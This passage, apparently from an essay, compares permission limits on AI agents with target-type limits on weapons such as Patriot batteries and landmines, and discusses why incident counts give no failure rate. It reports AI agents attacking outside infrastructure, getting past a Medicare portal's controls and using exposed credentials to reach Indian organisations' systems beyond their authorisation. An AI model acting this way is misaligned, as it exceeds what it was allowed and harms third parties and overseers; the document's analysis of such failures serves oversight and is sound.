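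Instructions may also help more than the Replit case suggests. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. A reduction to 1% would still have left seven of the 700 attacking agents, and one can be enough to break in.

### Cases from September and October 2026

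In September, OpenAI apologised to Australia after its agents accessed four government websites, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an agent got past the controls on one of them, a Medicare statistics portal, and accessed non-public files. Investigators found no patient records among the files.

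The same month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A company that fully trusted its external permissions could perhaps have released such a model, so the decision suggests that OpenAI also wanted the model itself to stay within its scope.

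On 15 October, India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI companies had told it about agents reaching the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that the agents read business records, including personal data. They used credentials that the organisations had left exposed and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. An unnamed official told the Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*).

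CERT-In said that the agents had exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks. A password works for whoever enters it, so an agent that finds one can gain access its developer never gave it. A developer who lists an agent's tools can't know what every exposed password on the internet would open. The developer can prevent such access by restricting which systems the agent can contact, and the organisations that run those systems can reduce the damage by limiting what each account can do.

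### Whether the limit or the recognition failed in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the performance of Patriot batteries in Iraq. The batteries had to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft. This was close to a target-type limit. Such a limit should be easy to apply to missiles, because they are military by nature and carry no people.

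On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The batteries' software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

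In both cases recognition failed, not the written limit, because nobody had decided that aircraft were permitted targets. But the Tornado case also shows how a sound limit can depend on a bad target profile. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry blamed several factors together. The Tornado's identification equipment, which identifies an aircraft as friendly to other forces, had failed. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too wide. They covered missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement also did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment wasn't working.

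American investigators put more weight on the aircraft's equipment. They also found that the crew that shot it down had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within procedures and rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible, because if the crew followed the rules and still shot down an ally, the rules were probably inadequate. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's crew had little chance of noticing the fault because their equipment seemed to be working normally.

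In the F/A-18 case, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. People took part in the decisions to fire, so these were not strikes by a fully autonomous weapon. But the Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. People who approve nearly every permission prompt from a coding agent may be in a similar position.

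Missiles were also very rare compared with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the chance of mistaking a friendly flight for a missile is *q*, and Patriot engages every missile, the expected share of its targets that are friendly is roughly

41,000*q* / (41,000*q* + 9)

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights make *q* about 0.005%, yet friendly aircraft were two of the eleven targets, or 18%. A target profile can classify almost every object correctly and still produce many wrong strikes if permitted targets are scarce. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better identification equipment and more control by operators. Stricter limits on target types would have changed little, because the batteries already had no role against aircraft.

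The Defense Science Board describes another incident, in which the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy air-defence system. A "by nature" rule would have permitted this target type. The rule restricts only the type of object, so whose it is must be established some other way.

### From restricted mines to banned ones

A 1980 protocol to the CCW restricted landmines without banning them. It prohibited armies from directing mines at civilians or using them indiscriminately, required them to record the locations of planned minefields, and limited the use of mines in towns. It didn't restrict what could set a mine off. A mine laid according to every rule could still explode under a farmer years later, because its target profile was a weight on the ground. The protocol also didn't apply to civil wars, in which armies and rebels laid many mines.

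States tightened these rules in 1996. They extended them to civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Armies had to keep most long-lasting anti-personnel mines in marked, fenced and guarded areas. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery had to destroy themselves, with no more than one in ten failing to do so within 30 days. They also needed a back-up mechanism so that no more than one in a thousand would still work after 120 days. Canada and many other states thought this was too weak, partly because governments could delay some of the requirements for up to nine years. In 1997 they agreed a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines.

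The record only partly supports the conclusion that partial limits don't work. States began signing the ban a year before the 1996 rules took effect in December 1998, so nobody had yet seen how well those rules would work. The ban is also partial, because it covers only mines designed for a person to set off. States replaced rules about how armies should lay and look after mines with a rule about what may trigger them, which is a kind of target-type limit.

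This supports the ICRC's emphasis on target types, especially for weapons that stay active after the people who placed them have left. Rules about fencing and guarding work only while someone keeps following them. Access to computers can also outlast its purpose. In India, agents got in partly through disused software interfaces that organisations had left reachable.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia. A clear rule about targets is easier to check than a rule about conduct, but states can still abandon it when they feel endangered.

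### Why these cases give no failure rate

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a use. Patriot's two mistakes amount to one in 20,500 friendly flights or two in eleven engagements. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one in twelve. AISI had left internet access open and set hard tasks, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no reason to look outside. Both organisations had also turned off safeguards that ordinary customers would have. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

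Incident reports also leave out most of the harm that limits prevented. If *H* is the number of harmful actions a limit stopped and *M* the number it missed, the share it stopped is

H / (H + M)

The number of harmful actions that got through doesn't show how often permissions work unless the number blocked is also known. Permissions that let three harmful actions through worked half the time if they blocked three others, and 99.9% of the time if they blocked 2,997. Benchmark researchers can count both numbers because they plant the attacks themselves, but none of the organisations in these cases seems to have published a count of blocked calls. OpenAI mentions a few refused attempts without giving a total.

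No one knows all of *M* either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, and neither had the Indian ones. iAfrica points out that governments therefore depend on AI companies to disclose what their agents did. Outside investigators also have limited access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, so the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

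Public databases also contain errors. The OECD entry on Replit, part of which is AI-generated, refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered his data. A count of irreversible harms based on such entries would wrongly include this case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 444* attributes the Tornado shootdown to the US Air Force, but the battery belonged to the Army.

Even a careful inquiry may not establish which failure mattered most. The Defense Science Board found there was often too little data to identify the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. According to The Decoder, METR, the evaluation group that employs two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wants inquiries into agents to establish which safeguards were active and whether planned fixes would address the root causes.

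A company could estimate *H* and *M* by having people review random samples of the calls its permissions refused and the calls its permissions allowed. The samples would have to be large. If one allowed call in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 1,000 has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful calls (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).
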